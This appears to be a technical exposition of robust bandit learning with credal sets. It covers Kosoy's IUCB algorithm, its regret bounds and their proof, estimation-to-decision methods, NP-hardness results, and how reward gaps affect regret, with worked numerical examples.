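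The outcome consists of the day's trips to the beach (y₁), to the cinema (y₂) and along the main road (y₃), each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A beach driver meets a red light with probability a₁/(a₁ + b₁) and then waits a₁/2 minutes on average. Adding up all the drivers gives

total waiting = ½ × [ (a₁²y₁ + b₁²y₃)/(a₁ + b₁) + (a₂²y₂ + b₂²y₃)/(a₂ + b₂) ],

and the reward is minus this total. A hypothesis is a pair of numbers, L for the expected number of leisure trips and M for the expected number of main-road trips. Its credal set contains every distribution under which y₁ + y₂ has mean L and y₃ has mean M. Nature can divide the leisure trips between the two destinations however it likes.

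Suppose L is 0.8, M is 0.05, and each duration must be between one and three minutes. A plan that favours the beach might give beach drivers one minute of red and three of green, and cinema drivers the reverse. Total waiting is 0.16 if everyone goes to the beach but 0.96 if everyone goes to the cinema. The maximin plan gives both groups one minute of red and two of green, so total waiting is 0.20 however the drivers divide, and V* is −0.20. The maximin plan stays the same even after a summer in which everyone went to the beach, because under the hypothesis, everyone could still go to the cinema tomorrow.

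Less traffic means less waiting, so the most favourable hypothesis has the lowest L and M that the data still allow. The learner is optimistic about how many people will drive and pessimistic about where they will go.

### How IUCB works

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (for "imprecise UCB"), keeps a confidence set of hypotheses, which at the start contains all of them. It then repeats the following cycle:

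1. It finds the hypothesis in the confidence set with the highest maximin value.
2. It pulls the arm that is the maximin choice under that hypothesis, again and again, and keeps the average of the outcomes.
3. After each pull, it measures how far each hypothesis in the set is from agreeing exactly with this average. The margin for noise after τ pulls is η/√τ, where η is a constant chosen in advance. The cycle ends once the worst-fitting hypothesis is at least 2(D_Z + 1) margins away, where D_Z is the dimension of the space that contains the hypotheses.
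4. It removes every hypothesis that is more than one margin away from agreement.

The confidence set may keep poorly fitting hypotheses for some time before the cycle ends. Because the algorithm waits before cutting the set, each cut reduces the largest disagreement by a factor of at least 2(D_Z + 1).

For the traffic lights, D_Z is 3, one dimension for each of the two totals and one for an overall scale that Kosoy's representation requires, so the factor is 8. To simplify, this example measures disagreement by the larger of the errors in L and M, sets the margin to 2/√τ, and assumes that the averages match the true totals. The most favourable hypothesis at the start is L = M = 0, which means empty roads. Every setting is then equally good, and in this example the learner sets all the lights to one minute. The worst-fitting hypotheses have M = 1, an error of 0.95, which equals eight margins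 after 284 days.

The first cut leaves values of L from about 0.68 to 0.92 and of M from 0 to 0.17. The most favourable remaining hypothesis has L = 0.68 and no traffic on the main road. The learner therefore gives leisure drivers the longest possible green, three minutes, and one minute of red. The true worst-case waiting under this plan is 0.2125, which is 0.0125 above the best plan's. But the errors still in the set are now about an eighth as large, so the second cycle takes about 64 times as long, or 18,000 days. A practical algorithm would update much more often, but the proof relies on the long cycles.

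The traffic light example shows how IUCB works but not why optimism is needed, because every light setting reveals both totals equally well. A learner that trusted its current averages would also learn them. Kosoy's doctor example does show why optimism is needed. The probability of one symptom is f(x) + θg(x), where x is the treatment, f and g are known functions, and θ depends on the patient. If g is zero at low doses, a doctor who prescribes only low doses learns nothing about θ. An optimistic doctor prescribes a higher dose if some plausible θ makes it the best choice, and the result then confirms or rules out that value.

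### The regret theorem

The theorem applies when each credal set consists of all distributions whose mean outcome satisfies certain linear equations. The equations may depend on the arm and the hypothesis. The traffic model has two of them, y₁ + y₂ = L and y₃ = M on average. The reward must also be a convex function of the outcome and must not change faster than the outcome does, which may require rescaling it. Kosoy then proves that, with η set according to the number of rounds, the maximin regret of IUCB is at most of the order of

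(R/S) × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √T + D_Z² × C,

up to logarithmic factors. The table gives the quantities in the first term for three problems.

| Quantity | Traffic lights | Doctor | Linear bandit with d features |
|---|---|---|---|
| D_Z, dimension of the space of hypotheses | 3 | 10 | d |
| D_W, number of equations | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| R, size of the largest hypothesis | at most 2 | at most 12 | at most 2 |
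| S, angle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resulting multiple of √T | 32 | 4,600 | 2d² |

R measures how sensitive the equations can be to a change in the outcome, relative to their lowest sensitivity over all arms and hypotheses. When R is large, an error in the average outcome can move the hypotheses a long way. Multiplying a hypothesis by a constant changes R but not the hypothesis's predictions, so the best bound comes from the scaling that makes R smallest.

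S is the sine of the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the boundary of the possible outcomes. Suppose the possible outcomes form a disc of radius 1, and a hypothesis restricts the mean outcome to a line across it. If the line passes 0.99 from the centre, the segment inside the disc extends 0.141 either side of its midpoint. At 0.98 from the centre, it extends 0.199. An error of 0.01 in the line's position therefore moves the ends of the segment by about 0.06, and the worst case is often at one of those ends. As the line approaches a tangent, S falls to 0 and the bound grows without limit.

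C is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. It appears only in a term that does not grow with √T, because the proof allows for one completely wasted round at the end of each cycle.

The number of arms does not appear. IUCB only pulls arms that are the maximin choice under some hypothesis, so a small hypothesis space keeps the set of relevant arms manageable even when there are infinitely many arms in total.

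The theorem is more informative about how regret grows than about how large it is. In the doctor's case, if rewards have a range of 1, a bound of 4,600√T exceeds the largest possible regret until T reaches about 21 million months, even before including the constants and logarithms. The bound shows that the average loss per month eventually goes to zero, but it gives no useful guarantee within a patient's lifetime.

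### Why the confidence set shrinks fast enough

The proof resembles the one for UCB, with cycles taking the place of arms. It first shows that the true hypothesis is very likely to survive every cut. Nature may change the distribution from day to day, but each day's mean satisfies the true equations, and because the equations are linear, so does the average of these means. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality then implies that the average outcome is close to satisfying them.

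While the true hypothesis remains in the set, the most favourable hypothesis promises at least V*. If the average outcome in a cycle satisfied that hypothesis's equations exactly, the average reward would be at least as high as promised. Otherwise the shortfall per round is at most proportional to the hypothesis's disagreement with the data, multiplied by a factor of order 1/S. Until the last round of a cycle, this disagreement is below 2(D_Z + 1) × η/√τ. A cycle of τ rounds therefore adds regret of at most the order of

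(1/S) × D_Z × η × √τ.

The remaining step is to count the cycles. Each cycle removes the hypotheses furthest from agreement, and Kosoy proves a lemma about how much volume such cuts remove. If we keep only the points of a D-dimensional convex body whose distance from a flat surface is at most 1/(D + 1) of the largest distance, we remove at least 1/e² of the volume, or about 13.5%. The cut has to be deeper in higher dimensions because most of the volume of a high-dimensional cone lies near its base, so cutting off only the tip removes very little.

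Repeated cuts make the volume fall exponentially, which cannot continue for long unless the set becomes very thin in some direction. Once its width in that direction is of order 1/√T, the remaining errors there add regret of at most order √T over the whole run. The proof then ignores that direction and repeats the argument with one dimension fewer. There are only D_Z dimensions to go through, so the number of cycles with substantial regret is at most about

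6.9 × D_Z² × ln(D_Z × R × √T).

For the traffic lights over 10,000 days, this allows about 400 cycles, although the simplified run above would still be in its second.

If there are m such cycles, the sum of √τ over them is at most √(mT), for the same reason that UCB's regret is largest when the pulls are spread evenly. When m is of order D_Z² log T, this sum contributes one factor of D_Z to the regret bound. The other factor of D_Z comes from the stopping test, and R and the power of D_W come from η.

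Kosoy and Pathak also use optimism, but their algorithm grows a set rather than shrinking one. The set is an estimate of the mean outcomes nature can produce with each arm, and it starts very small. The algorithm pulls the arm with the best worst case over this set, and adds a new outcome when the average over a block of rounds falls outside it. In effect, the algorithm assumes that nature can produce only outcomes close to those already seen. Underestimating nature's freedom makes the arms look better than they are, as choosing the most favourable hypothesis does.

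### Comparison with ordinary linear bandits

In an ordinary linear bandit with d features, IUCB's regret bound grows as d²√T. Dani, Hayes and Kakade showed in 2008 that the best possible order is d√T, up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm, which Kosoy calls Confidence Ball, estimates the weights by least squares from all past data and surrounds the estimate with an ellipsoid of plausible weights. In each round it pulls the arm with the highest mean under any weights in the ellipsoid. With 20 features, IUCB's bound is larger by a factor of 20, so it needs about 400 times as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret per round.

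Confidence Ball's regret bound has large constants, as IUCB's does. The explicit bound that Kosoy quotes for it is d × √(3072 T (ln T)³) + 2. With five features and rewards between −1 and 1, this exceeds the largest possible regret for more than 100 million rounds.

Kosoy and Pathak point out that the dependence on T cannot improve, because a learner for the robust problem also has to solve ordinary linear bandits. Appel and Kosoy later removed the extra factor of d with a different but computationally inefficient algorithm.

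## Which model classes can be learned, and at what computing cost

The guarantee for IUCB applies only to hypotheses made of linear equations. In two noiseless toy models by Kosoy, a learner can find the right equation after a few mistakes, but may need an enormous number of rounds to find the right inequality.

### Equations and inequalities

Suppose a shop divides its advertising budget among 20 channels each day. It sells two products, with profits of 1 and 0.5 per unit. Under each hypothesis, every channel has a weight, and the total number of units sold equals the weighted sum of the spending. Those sales can divide between the two products in any way. In the worst case, every customer buys the less profitable product, so the worst-case profit is half the predicted number of units sold.

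Like IUCB, the learner is optimistic. Among the hypotheses whose equations have held so far, it picks the one with the highest predicted worst-case profit and uses the budget that achieves it under that hypothesis. The predicted profit is at least V*, so a day that earns at least that much is not a mistake.

If the profit is lower than promised, the day's sales violate the chosen hypothesis's equation, because the promised profit was the lowest among all outcomes that satisfy it. The learner discards this hypothesis and any others that the sales contradict. The remaining hypotheses all satisfy a new linear equation that the discarded one violates, so they span a space at least one dimension smaller. The number of mistakes is therefore at most the dimension of the original space, which here is 21, one for each weight and one for the coefficient of total sales.

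In the model with inequalities, arms and hypotheses are points on a sphere of radius 1. Under hypothesis h, arm a gives a reward of at least h·a, the dot product of the two points. This lower bound is 1 when a = h and falls as the points move apart, so V* is 1.

Suppose nature pays exactly 1 − ε for every arm whose floor is at most 1 − ε. A reward of 1 − ε from arm a contradicts only the hypotheses with h·a > 1 − ε. The squared distance between two points on the sphere is 2 − 2h·a, so these hypotheses are the ones within √(2ε) of a. Each pull rules out a small cap around the chosen arm, and the learner loses ε per round until one of its caps contains the true h. If the surface of the sphere has d dimensions, covering it takes at least of the order of

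(1/√ε)^d = ε^(−d/2)

caps. With ε = 0.02, each cap has a radius of 0.2. On an ordinary sphere in three-dimensional space, a cap covers 1% of the surface, so the learner may need 100 pulls. If the points have 11 coordinates instead of three, it may need more than 80 million. By contrast, if each hypothesis stated that the reward equals h·a, 11 pulls would be enough to work out h exactly.

The floors in the analysis of ordinary UCB are also inequalities, but with K arms there are only K floors to learn. On the sphere, the number of caps corresponds to K.

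An equation can also behave almost like an inequality. Suppose a rare signal can follow a pull, and each hypothesis states that the signal's probability is 0.001 times the amount by which the arm's mean reward exceeds h·a. A probability cannot be negative, so the equation implies that the mean reward is at least h·a. But the signal's probability is at most 1 in 500, so for the first few hundred rounds the equation gives the learner little more information than the inequality would. The solutions of this equation meet the boundary of the possible outcomes at a shallow angle, with a sine of about 0.001. This sine is the quantity S in IUCB's regret bound.

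In a 2024 thesis, Kosoy proves that the dependence on S is unavoidable, including in the limit where a hypothesis allows every mean outcome on one side of a plane. Other lower bounds in the thesis show that a regret bound must also depend on the dimension of the hypothesis space and on R, which measures how sensitive the equations are to the outcome. These quantities therefore reflect the difficulty of the problem, not just the way IUCB's bound is proved.

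### Measuring how hard a class is to learn

Appel and Kosoy developed a theory for hypotheses of any form by adapting the decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster and colleagues introduced for models that give each arm a single distribution. The coefficient measures how much reward a learner must give up to tell the models apart.

The learner starts from a belief, which predicts a distribution of outcomes for every arm. It then needs to know which models are compatible with that belief. For two sets of distributions B and C, Appel and Kosoy define a one-way distance,

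D(B → C) = max over P in B of the min over Q in C of D(P, Q).

D(P, Q) is the Hellinger distance, whose square, for finitely many outcomes, is 1 minus the sum of √(P(y) × Q(y)) over all outcomes y. Suppose the belief is that a coin lands heads with probability 0.57, and a model allows any probability from 0.4 to 0.6. The distance from the belief to the model is 0, because the model allows 0.57. The distance from the model to the belief is 0.12, because the model also allows 0.4, the allowed probability farthest from 0.57. Only the distance from the belief to the model matters for learning, because data can't contradict a model just by reflecting only some of the probabilities it allows.

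The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient for a belief is

min over p, max over w, of E[V(M) − f(a)], subject to E[D²(belief(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε².

The learner draws arm a from the distribution p. The weights w on models M sum to at most 1, V(M) is the maximin value under M, and f(a) is the reward that the belief predicts for arm a. The coefficient is the largest average shortfall against models that playing the chosen arms would not clearly distinguish from the belief.

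Suppose the steady arm has mean 0.5, the variable arm's lowest mean is either 0.4 or 0.6, and each arm pays 1 or 0. The belief predicts a mean of 0.4 for the variable arm. The model with a lowest mean of 0.4 fits this belief exactly and has a maximin value of 0.5. The model with a lowest mean of 0.6 has a maximin value of 0.6, and its squared distance from the belief is 0.0202 for the variable arm and 0 for the steady arm.

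If the learner pulls the variable arm with probability q, its shortfall is 0.1q under the lower floor and 0.1 + 0.1q under the higher one. The constraint limits the weight on the higher floor to ε²/(0.0202q), which makes the largest average shortfall

0.1q + 0.1ε² / (0.0202q).

The coefficient is smallest, at 1.4ε, when q, the fraction of pulls given to the variable arm, is about 7ε. With ε = 0.01, the learner should pull that arm about 7% of the time, and the coefficient is 0.014.

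The word "fuzzy" refers to the weights. The original version for ordinary models gives no weight to any model beyond the distance limit. In the fuzzy version, a model at twice the permitted squared distance still gets half the weight. Without this change, Appel and Kosoy could not bound the regret against models just outside the limit.

### Turning estimates into decisions

Their algorithm, E2D (for "Estimations to Decisions"), repeats four steps in each round:

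1. An estimator predicts a distribution of outcomes for every arm.
2. The algorithm finds the distribution over arms that gives the lowest shortfall in the formula above.
3. It draws an arm from that distribution and observes the outcome.
4. It discards every model whose total squared distance from the predictions so far is too large.

The estimator's predictions must stay close to the true model and must not overstate the rewards. With ordinary models, accurate predictions cannot overstate rewards by much, but with credal sets they can. For example, the true model might specify only that an arm's mean is at least 0.7. If the actual mean stays at 0.8 and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9, every prediction is consistent with the model but 0.1 too high.

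Appel and Kosoy solve this with a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions stray from its credal sets. Another bettor, a pessimist, makes money when the predictions overstate rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can win more than all the money in the market, so neither kind of error can continue for long. For finitely many hypotheses, the total squared distance between the predictions and the true hypothesis's credal sets is at most ln(2 × number of hypotheses / δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, and the total overstatement is of order √T.

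E2D's regret is at most 2T times the coefficient, plus the overstatement and a small allowance for failure. In the coefficient, ε² is the bound on total squared distance divided by T. For the steady and variable arms over 10,000 rounds, with δ = 0.0001, this regret bound is at least about 1,500, compared with 609 for ordinary UCB. The theory is more useful for determining which classes can be learned at all.

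The table shows how the upper and lower bounds on regret depend on the rate at which the coefficient shrinks with ε. It ignores logarithmic factors and estimation error.

| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | none |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm has regret of order T^p for some p < 1. The bounds do not match, but together they separate learnable classes from the others. A class is learnable if its coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and an estimator exists whose total errors grow more slowly than T. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, the class is not learnable.

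A learnable class can still take impractically long to learn. In the inequality model, a learner could run UCB on a fine grid of arms, with the spacing chosen to balance the number of grid points against the reward lost between them. Its regret would be of order T^(1 − 2/(d+4)), up to logarithmic factors, so the model is learnable for any fixed d. But for d = 10 this rate is about T^0.86, and the argument with caps shows that no algorithm can do better than T^0.8.

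### Better rates for linear and sequential problems

For linear equations with finitely many outcomes, the theory gives regret of the order of

D_Z × (1/S + 1) × R × √(D_W × T),

up to logarithmic factors. The bound for IUCB grows with the square of D_Z, the dimension of the hypothesis space.

Appel and Kosoy also treat tabular episodic reinforcement learning. Each episode has H steps, and at each step the learner is in one of S states and chooses one of A actions. (S now means the number of states.) Nature chooses the reward and the next state from a credal set. To treat this as a bandit problem, they take the learner's policy for a whole episode as the arm and everything that happens in the episode as the outcome.

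The space of all such hypotheses has infinitely many dimensions, so each hypothesis is replaced with a simpler one. The simpler hypothesis specifies one recommended action in each state and a single inequality for what follows from that action. If the original is true, so is its replacement, and low regret under the replacement means low regret under the original. The inequalities are manageable because there are only finitely many states and actions.

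Tian and colleagues had achieved regret of order T^(2/3) for this kind of problem. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a third bound, using a more demanding benchmark but not letting the opponent react to the learner's current action. The table puts all three bounds on the same scale, with a reward of at most 1/H per step. The last two columns give the regret per episode for five steps, ten states per step and four actions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

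| Result | Order of total regret | Polynomial time | 1 million episodes | 1 billion episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | H × (SA)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) | yes | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| Appel and Kosoy | H × √(S³AT) | no | 0.32 | 0.010 |
| Liu and colleagues | H^(3/2) × S × √(AT) | no | 0.22 | 0.007 |

Appel and Kosoy's √T bound is smaller only when T exceeds about S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes in this example.

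Liu and colleagues also explain why a common approach has trouble getting below T^(2/3). The approach runs a separate bandit algorithm in every state, and each algorithm relies on running estimates of the losses at later steps. Suppose a game has two steps, and the loss at the second step is 0 for the first 990,000 episodes and 1 in each of the last 10,000. The running average of that loss never exceeds 0.01. Over the last 10,000 episodes, the estimated losses passed back to the first step therefore add up to only about 50, while the true losses add up to 10,000.

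Restarting the estimates every W episodes limits the regret from this lag to about W, but the learner must repeatedly relearn from small samples, which adds regret of about T/√W. Setting W to T^(2/3) makes the two terms equal and gives total regret of about T^(2/3). Liu and colleagues prove that their earlier algorithm, run with a fixed parameter, has regret of at least this order on some games.

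The new algorithm avoids the problem by keeping a list of possible tables of future losses and judging each table by the results of whole episodes. The list can contain up to (HT + 1)^S tables, where H is the number of steps per episode, T is the number of episodes and S is the total number of states across all steps. With five steps, 1,000 episodes and 20 states, that is about 10^74 tables. Finding an algorithm that achieves √T regret in polynomial time remains an open problem for these games.

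### A fast algorithm for linear equations

Kosoy and Pathak solved the corresponding problem for a class of bandits with linear equations. The arms x form a ball, as do the outcomes y, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis states that the mean outcome satisfies

Cy + Bx + d = 0,

where C, B and d are unknown to the learner. An efficient learner must run in time polynomial in T and the size of the problem, and its regret must grow no faster than some power of T below 1. Without a condition on the rate, the definition would mean little. A learner that needs exponential time could put off its calculations until so many rounds had passed that the time was polynomial in T.

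Kosoy and Pathak combine each arm and mean outcome into a vector, (1, x, y). The true equations restrict these vectors to a subspace, and the learner must find the directions in it that nature uses. Because outcomes are noisy, one observation cannot establish a new direction. The learner instead keeps an ellipsoid of vectors it treats as possible and stretches it as evidence comes in.

The simpler algorithm pulls one arm throughout each block of n rounds. If the ellipsoid contains no outcome for some arm, the algorithm pulls that arm. Otherwise, it pulls the arm with the best worst case over the outcomes in the ellipsoid. If the block's average outcome lies outside the ellipsoid, the algorithm stretches the ellipsoid to include it.

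A block that leaves the ellipsoid unchanged costs little. Its average outcome was one the learner had allowed for, so its average reward was at least as high as promised, and the promise was at most about 1/√n below V*. A block that changes the ellipsoid can lose up to the full range of rewards in every round. But each change multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least √2, which limits the number of changes to the order of log n. Total regret is therefore of the order of

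n log n + T/√n,

and choosing n = T^(2/3) gives regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

This algorithm finishes every block, even if the outcomes soon turn out to be far from what it expected. The improved version can stop early. It also replaces the hard edge of the ellipsoid with a penalty, and pulls the arm with the highest value of

min over all outcomes y of [ r(x, y) + λ × p(x, y) ].

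p is the squared distance of (1, x, y) from the origin, measured in units of the ellipsoid's radius in that direction, so p is high for outcomes that the learner has little evidence for. The learner ends the block and stretches the ellipsoid when the number of pulls in the block times the p of the average outcome so far reaches 1. A block therefore lasts two pulls if p is 0.5 and 1,000 pulls if p is 0.001.

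To see why this works, note that the reward for an outcome can fall short of the arm's true worst-case value by at most c√p, where c depends on the dimensions, S and logarithms of T. For any λ,

c√p ≤ λp + c²/4λ.

Choosing the arm by the penalised score then guarantees that V* exceeds the block's average reward by at most the right-hand side. The stopping rule keeps the first term below 4λ for the whole block, however long it is. The second term adds c²/4λ per round. There are about log T blocks, so the total is of order λ log T + T/λ. Setting λ = √T gives √T regret, up to logarithmic factors.

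Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly by themselves. The OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √T.

The constants are still large. With two-dimensional arms and outcomes, S = 1, and a reward that changes by at most 1 per unit change in the outcome, the explicit bound exceeds the largest possible regret for more than 200 billion rounds.

### Why the shape of the sets affects the computing time

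To choose an arm, the learner maximises a score that is itself a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to turn the inner minimum into a maximum, which leaves one joint maximisation. This problem has a quadratic objective and six quadratic constraints in any number of dimensions. Such problems can have many local maxima, but Bienstock showed in 2016 how to solve them to high accuracy in polynomial time when the number of constraints is fixed. The learner solves the problem only once per block, which is about 100 times in a million rounds in the two-dimensional example.

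A ball requires only one quadratic constraint in any number of dimensions. Shapes with flat faces need a constraint for each face, and the number of faces usually grows with the dimension. The method is then no longer efficient. Kosoy and Pathak prove that for several such shapes no other method is efficient either, unless every problem in the class NP has a fast algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt.

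| Change to the problem | Effect |
|---|---|
| Outcomes form a simplex | NP-hard |
| Arms form a simplex | still easy |
| Arms form a cube or another general polytope | NP-hard |
| Equations multiply arm, outcome and hypothesis together | NP-hard |

A simplex generalises a triangle to more dimensions. Problems with finitely many outcomes naturally give rise to one, because the outcome probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so the hardness result for outcomes is a serious limitation. A simplex of arms does not cause this difficulty, because it has few corners and no other arm is better than a random choice among them. The learner can therefore run Exp3, the adversarial bandit algorithm, on the corners alone.

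A cube has far more corners. Kosoy and Pathak use this to encode the maximum-cut problem, the problem of splitting the vertices of a graph into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. An arm gives each vertex a number between −1 and 1. The outcome has one coordinate for each edge, whose mean must be proportional to the difference between the numbers at the edge's ends, and one free coordinate, which is the reward.

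The whole outcome must lie in a ball, so larger edge coordinates leave nature less room to lower the reward. The best arm therefore maximises the sum of the squared differences. This sum is largest at a corner of the cube, where every number is −1 or 1 and the sum equals four times the number of edges between the two groups. With 50 vertices, the cube has about 10^15 corners.

In this example, finding a near-optimal arm is hard even if the learner knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak show that learning is hard as well, because a fast learner could be used to find such an arm quickly. They run the learner against a simulated nature that always makes the worst choice under the known hypothesis, then pick the arm the learner played in a randomly chosen round. If the learner's average regret is low, that arm is probably close to the best one.

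IUCB also applies to the problem with three-way products and has regret of order √T on it. The data are therefore sufficient to learn the class, but under the same assumption about NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can use them to keep regret low.

Learning can be hard even when planning is easy. In Kosoy and Pathak's example, a hypothesis is a hidden group of k people out of n, and an arm is a guess at the group. After each guess, the learner sees which pairs of people know each other. Everyone in the hidden group knows everyone else in it, but nature can freely choose which other pairs know each other. The reward is the share of pairs in the guessed group who know each other. A learner that knows the hidden group can guess it and be sure of a reward of 1.

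Suppose nature shows the same list in every round. If the list contains any group of k people who all know each other, that group could be the hidden one, so V* is 1. A learner with low regret must find such a group, which is the NP-hard clique problem. With 100 people and groups of ten, there are about 17 trillion possible groups. The first list contains all the information the learner will ever get, so later rounds only give it more time to compute.

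## How minimum reward gaps affect the guarantees

The √T bounds on maximin regret hold however close together the arms are. In an ordinary bandit, a fixed gap between the best arm and the others reduces regret from order √T to order log T. With credal sets, a gap between the arms' worst-case values is not enough by itself to give this reduction.

### Why a fixed gap gives logarithmic regret

In a run of T rounds, the UCB rule pulls an arm with gap Δ at most about 8 ln T / Δ² times. Telling apart two means that differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² pulls. The factor of ln T arises because a learner that wrongly gives up on the best arm loses Δ in every remaining round, so it must keep the probability of this mistake to about 1/T.

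Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, prove that even a learner that knows the gap cannot avoid the logarithm. In their example, arm 1 always pays 0. Arm 2's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is either −Δ or +Δ. Let N be the expected number of times the learner pulls arm 2 when its mean is −Δ. Only these pulls can show which case is true, and the larger of the learner's two expected regrets is at least

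(Δ/2) × [N + (T/4) × exp(−2Δ²N)].

The first term is the regret from pulling a bad arm, and the second accounts for the risk of abandoning a good one. The sum is smallest when N = ln(TΔ²/2) / (2Δ²), so the regret is at least ln(TΔ²/2) / (4Δ). For a gap of 0.1, this bound is about 10 over 10,000 rounds and 21 over a million. If the gap is only 2/√T, the bound is about 0.09√T, the same order as the gap-independent rate.

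### Knowing the best mean as well

If the learner knows both the gap and the best mean, its regret can stay bounded however long the run lasts. Bubeck and colleagues trace this observation to Lai and Robbins in 1984. Suppose a learner knows that one of two arms has mean 0.6 and the other 0.5, but not which is which. Bubeck and colleagues' rule uses a threshold of 0.55, halfway between the two means. After trying each arm once, the learner pulls the arm with the higher average if that average is above 0.55. Otherwise it pulls both arms.

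The learner can pull B either because B's average is above 0.55 or because A's average was below 0.55 and the learner pulled both arms. By Hoeffding's inequality, each of these errors has probability at most exp(−NΔ²/2) after N pulls of the arm concerned. For each error, these probabilities sum to at most 2/Δ², or 200, over all N. The learner therefore pulls B at most about 400 times in expectation, and its regret is at most about 40, even over a billion rounds. Without this knowledge, the long-run lower bound of 4.9 ln T would be about 100 after that many rounds.

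The logarithm disappears because the learner can compare an arm's average with a fixed threshold of 0.55. If A starts badly, the learner does not settle on B, because B's average will soon fall below 0.55 and the learner will return to A.

This rule is sensitive to the value of the gap. If the learner knew only that the gap was at least 0.01, it would set its threshold at 0.595. A's average could then stay below the threshold for much longer, and the same argument would give a regret bound of about 2,000. Bubeck and colleagues reduce this regret with a second rule. When every average is below the threshold, the learner picks each arm with probability inversely proportional to the squared distance between that arm's average and the best mean. If ε is the known lower limit on the gaps, each inferior arm adds regret of order log(1/ε) / Δ.

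### When the set of reward models is enough

A learner may not need either number if it knows how the arms' means are related. Lattimore and Munos (2014), in *Bounded Regret for Finite-Armed Structured Bandits*, study learners with a restricted set of reward models. They prove that regret stays bounded if, in every model where the best arm's mean is close to its true value, that arm also has the highest mean. A good learner pulls the best arm in most rounds anyway, so it learns enough to identify that arm as the best without extra exploration.

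In their example, a company decides each week whether to buy a new kind of advertising. It knows its profit without advertising, which we can set to 0, but not the average gain θ from advertising. If θ is positive, advertising is the best choice and reveals that θ is positive, so regret is at most of the order of log(1/θ) / θ, however many weeks pass. If θ is negative, the best choice is not to advertise, which reveals nothing about θ, and regret grows like log T over T weeks.

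A learner can avoid this logarithm only by risking much more regret when advertising makes money. Suppose weekly results have a standard deviation of 1 and θ is either −0.1 or 0.1. Lattimore and Munos's lower bound implies that a learner whose regret is only 5 over a million rounds when advertising loses money must have regret of at least 6,700 when it makes money.

Lattimore and Munos's algorithm, UCB-S, picks the best arm under the most favourable model that the data allow. This optimism can make its regret unbounded where another method would keep regret bounded. Suppose the best mean is known to be 0. Either arm 1 has mean 0 and arm 2 has mean −1, or arm 1 has mean −Δ and arm 2 has mean 0, for some unknown Δ of at most 1. In the first case, arm 1's confidence interval always includes means slightly below 0, so UCB-S can never rule out that arm 2 is best. It keeps choosing arm 2, which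 adds 1 to the regret each time. Lattimore and Munos observe that a little risk aversion solves this problem.

Bubeck and colleagues had used the same example to argue that an algorithm that knows only the best mean still has regret of order log T / Δ for some gap. Lattimore and Munos disproved this with an algorithm that strongly favours arm 1. The two cases are hard to tell apart only when Δ is small, and then pulling arm 1 by mistake adds little regret. The algorithm's regret is bounded in the first case and at most of order log log(1/Δ) / Δ in the second.

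### The maximin gap

The maximin gap of an arm is V* minus the arm's worst-case value. This gap equals the ordinary gap if nature cannot vary the means. Otherwise it depends on the lowest mean nature could give the arm, which may be much lower than any mean nature actually chooses.

Suppose arm 1 always pays 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0. Arm 2 also pays 1 or 0, and there are two possibilities for its mean:

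- In the free case, nature can set it anywhere between 0 and 1 in each round.
- In the fixed case, it is always 0.5 + δ, for some small δ.

In the free case, V* is 0.5 and arm 2's worst-case value is 0, so the maximin gap is 0.5. The learner would soon notice if nature held arm 2 at 0, but nature can hold it at 0.5 − δ instead, which makes the free case look almost the same as the fixed one. The learner then loses δ on each pull of arm 2 in the free case, and on each pull of arm 1 in the fixed case.

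Let δ be 1/(4√T), which is 0.0025 for 10,000 rounds. The two possible means of arm 2 are then 0.4975 and 0.5025. Even if the learner pulled arm 2 in every round, the average reward would have a standard deviation of 0.005, as large as the difference between the two means.

To turn this into a regret bound, we can use the lemma behind the proof of Bubeck and colleagues. In any round, the probability of pulling arm 2 in the free case plus the probability of pulling arm 1 in the fixed case is at least ½ exp(−D). Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how well the data distinguish the two cases. Each pull of arm 2 adds about 8δ² to D and pulls of arm 1 add nothing, so D is at most about 8δ²T = 0.5. The two probabilities therefore add up to at least 0.30, and the two regrets to at least

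0.30 × δ × T ≈ 0.076√T.

At least one of the regrets is then 0.038√T or more. This lower bound is only about 4 over 10,000 rounds, but it grows faster than log T.

The fixed case's small maximin gap of δ is not solely responsible, because regret of order √T also occurs in a symmetric pair of cases with a large maximin gap. In one, arm 1 has a fixed mean of 0.5 and arm 2 is free. In the other, the arms swap roles. Both cases have V* = 0.5 and a maximin gap of 0.5. If nature holds the free arm at 0.5 − 1/(2√T), the same calculation gives regret of at least 0.076√T in one of the two cases. This bound holds even if the learner knows V* and the maximin gap in advance, whereas knowing the best mean and the gap gives bounded regret in an ordinary bandit.

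Nature's choice of δ depends on T here, because maximin regret is defined by the worst nature policy for each run length, and nature can use smaller values of δ in longer runs. If nature instead kept the free arm at 0.499 forever, UCB's regret would eventually grow only logarithmically.

A stronger kind of gap does help. Let M be the highest mean that nature can give an inferior arm, and suppose that M is below V*. The argument for ordinary bandits then works with M and V* in place of the two means, so UCB stops pulling the inferior arm after about 8 ln T / (V* − M)² pulls. N pulls of an arm can add regret of at most about √(2N ln T), so this arm adds at most about

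4 ln T / (V* − M).

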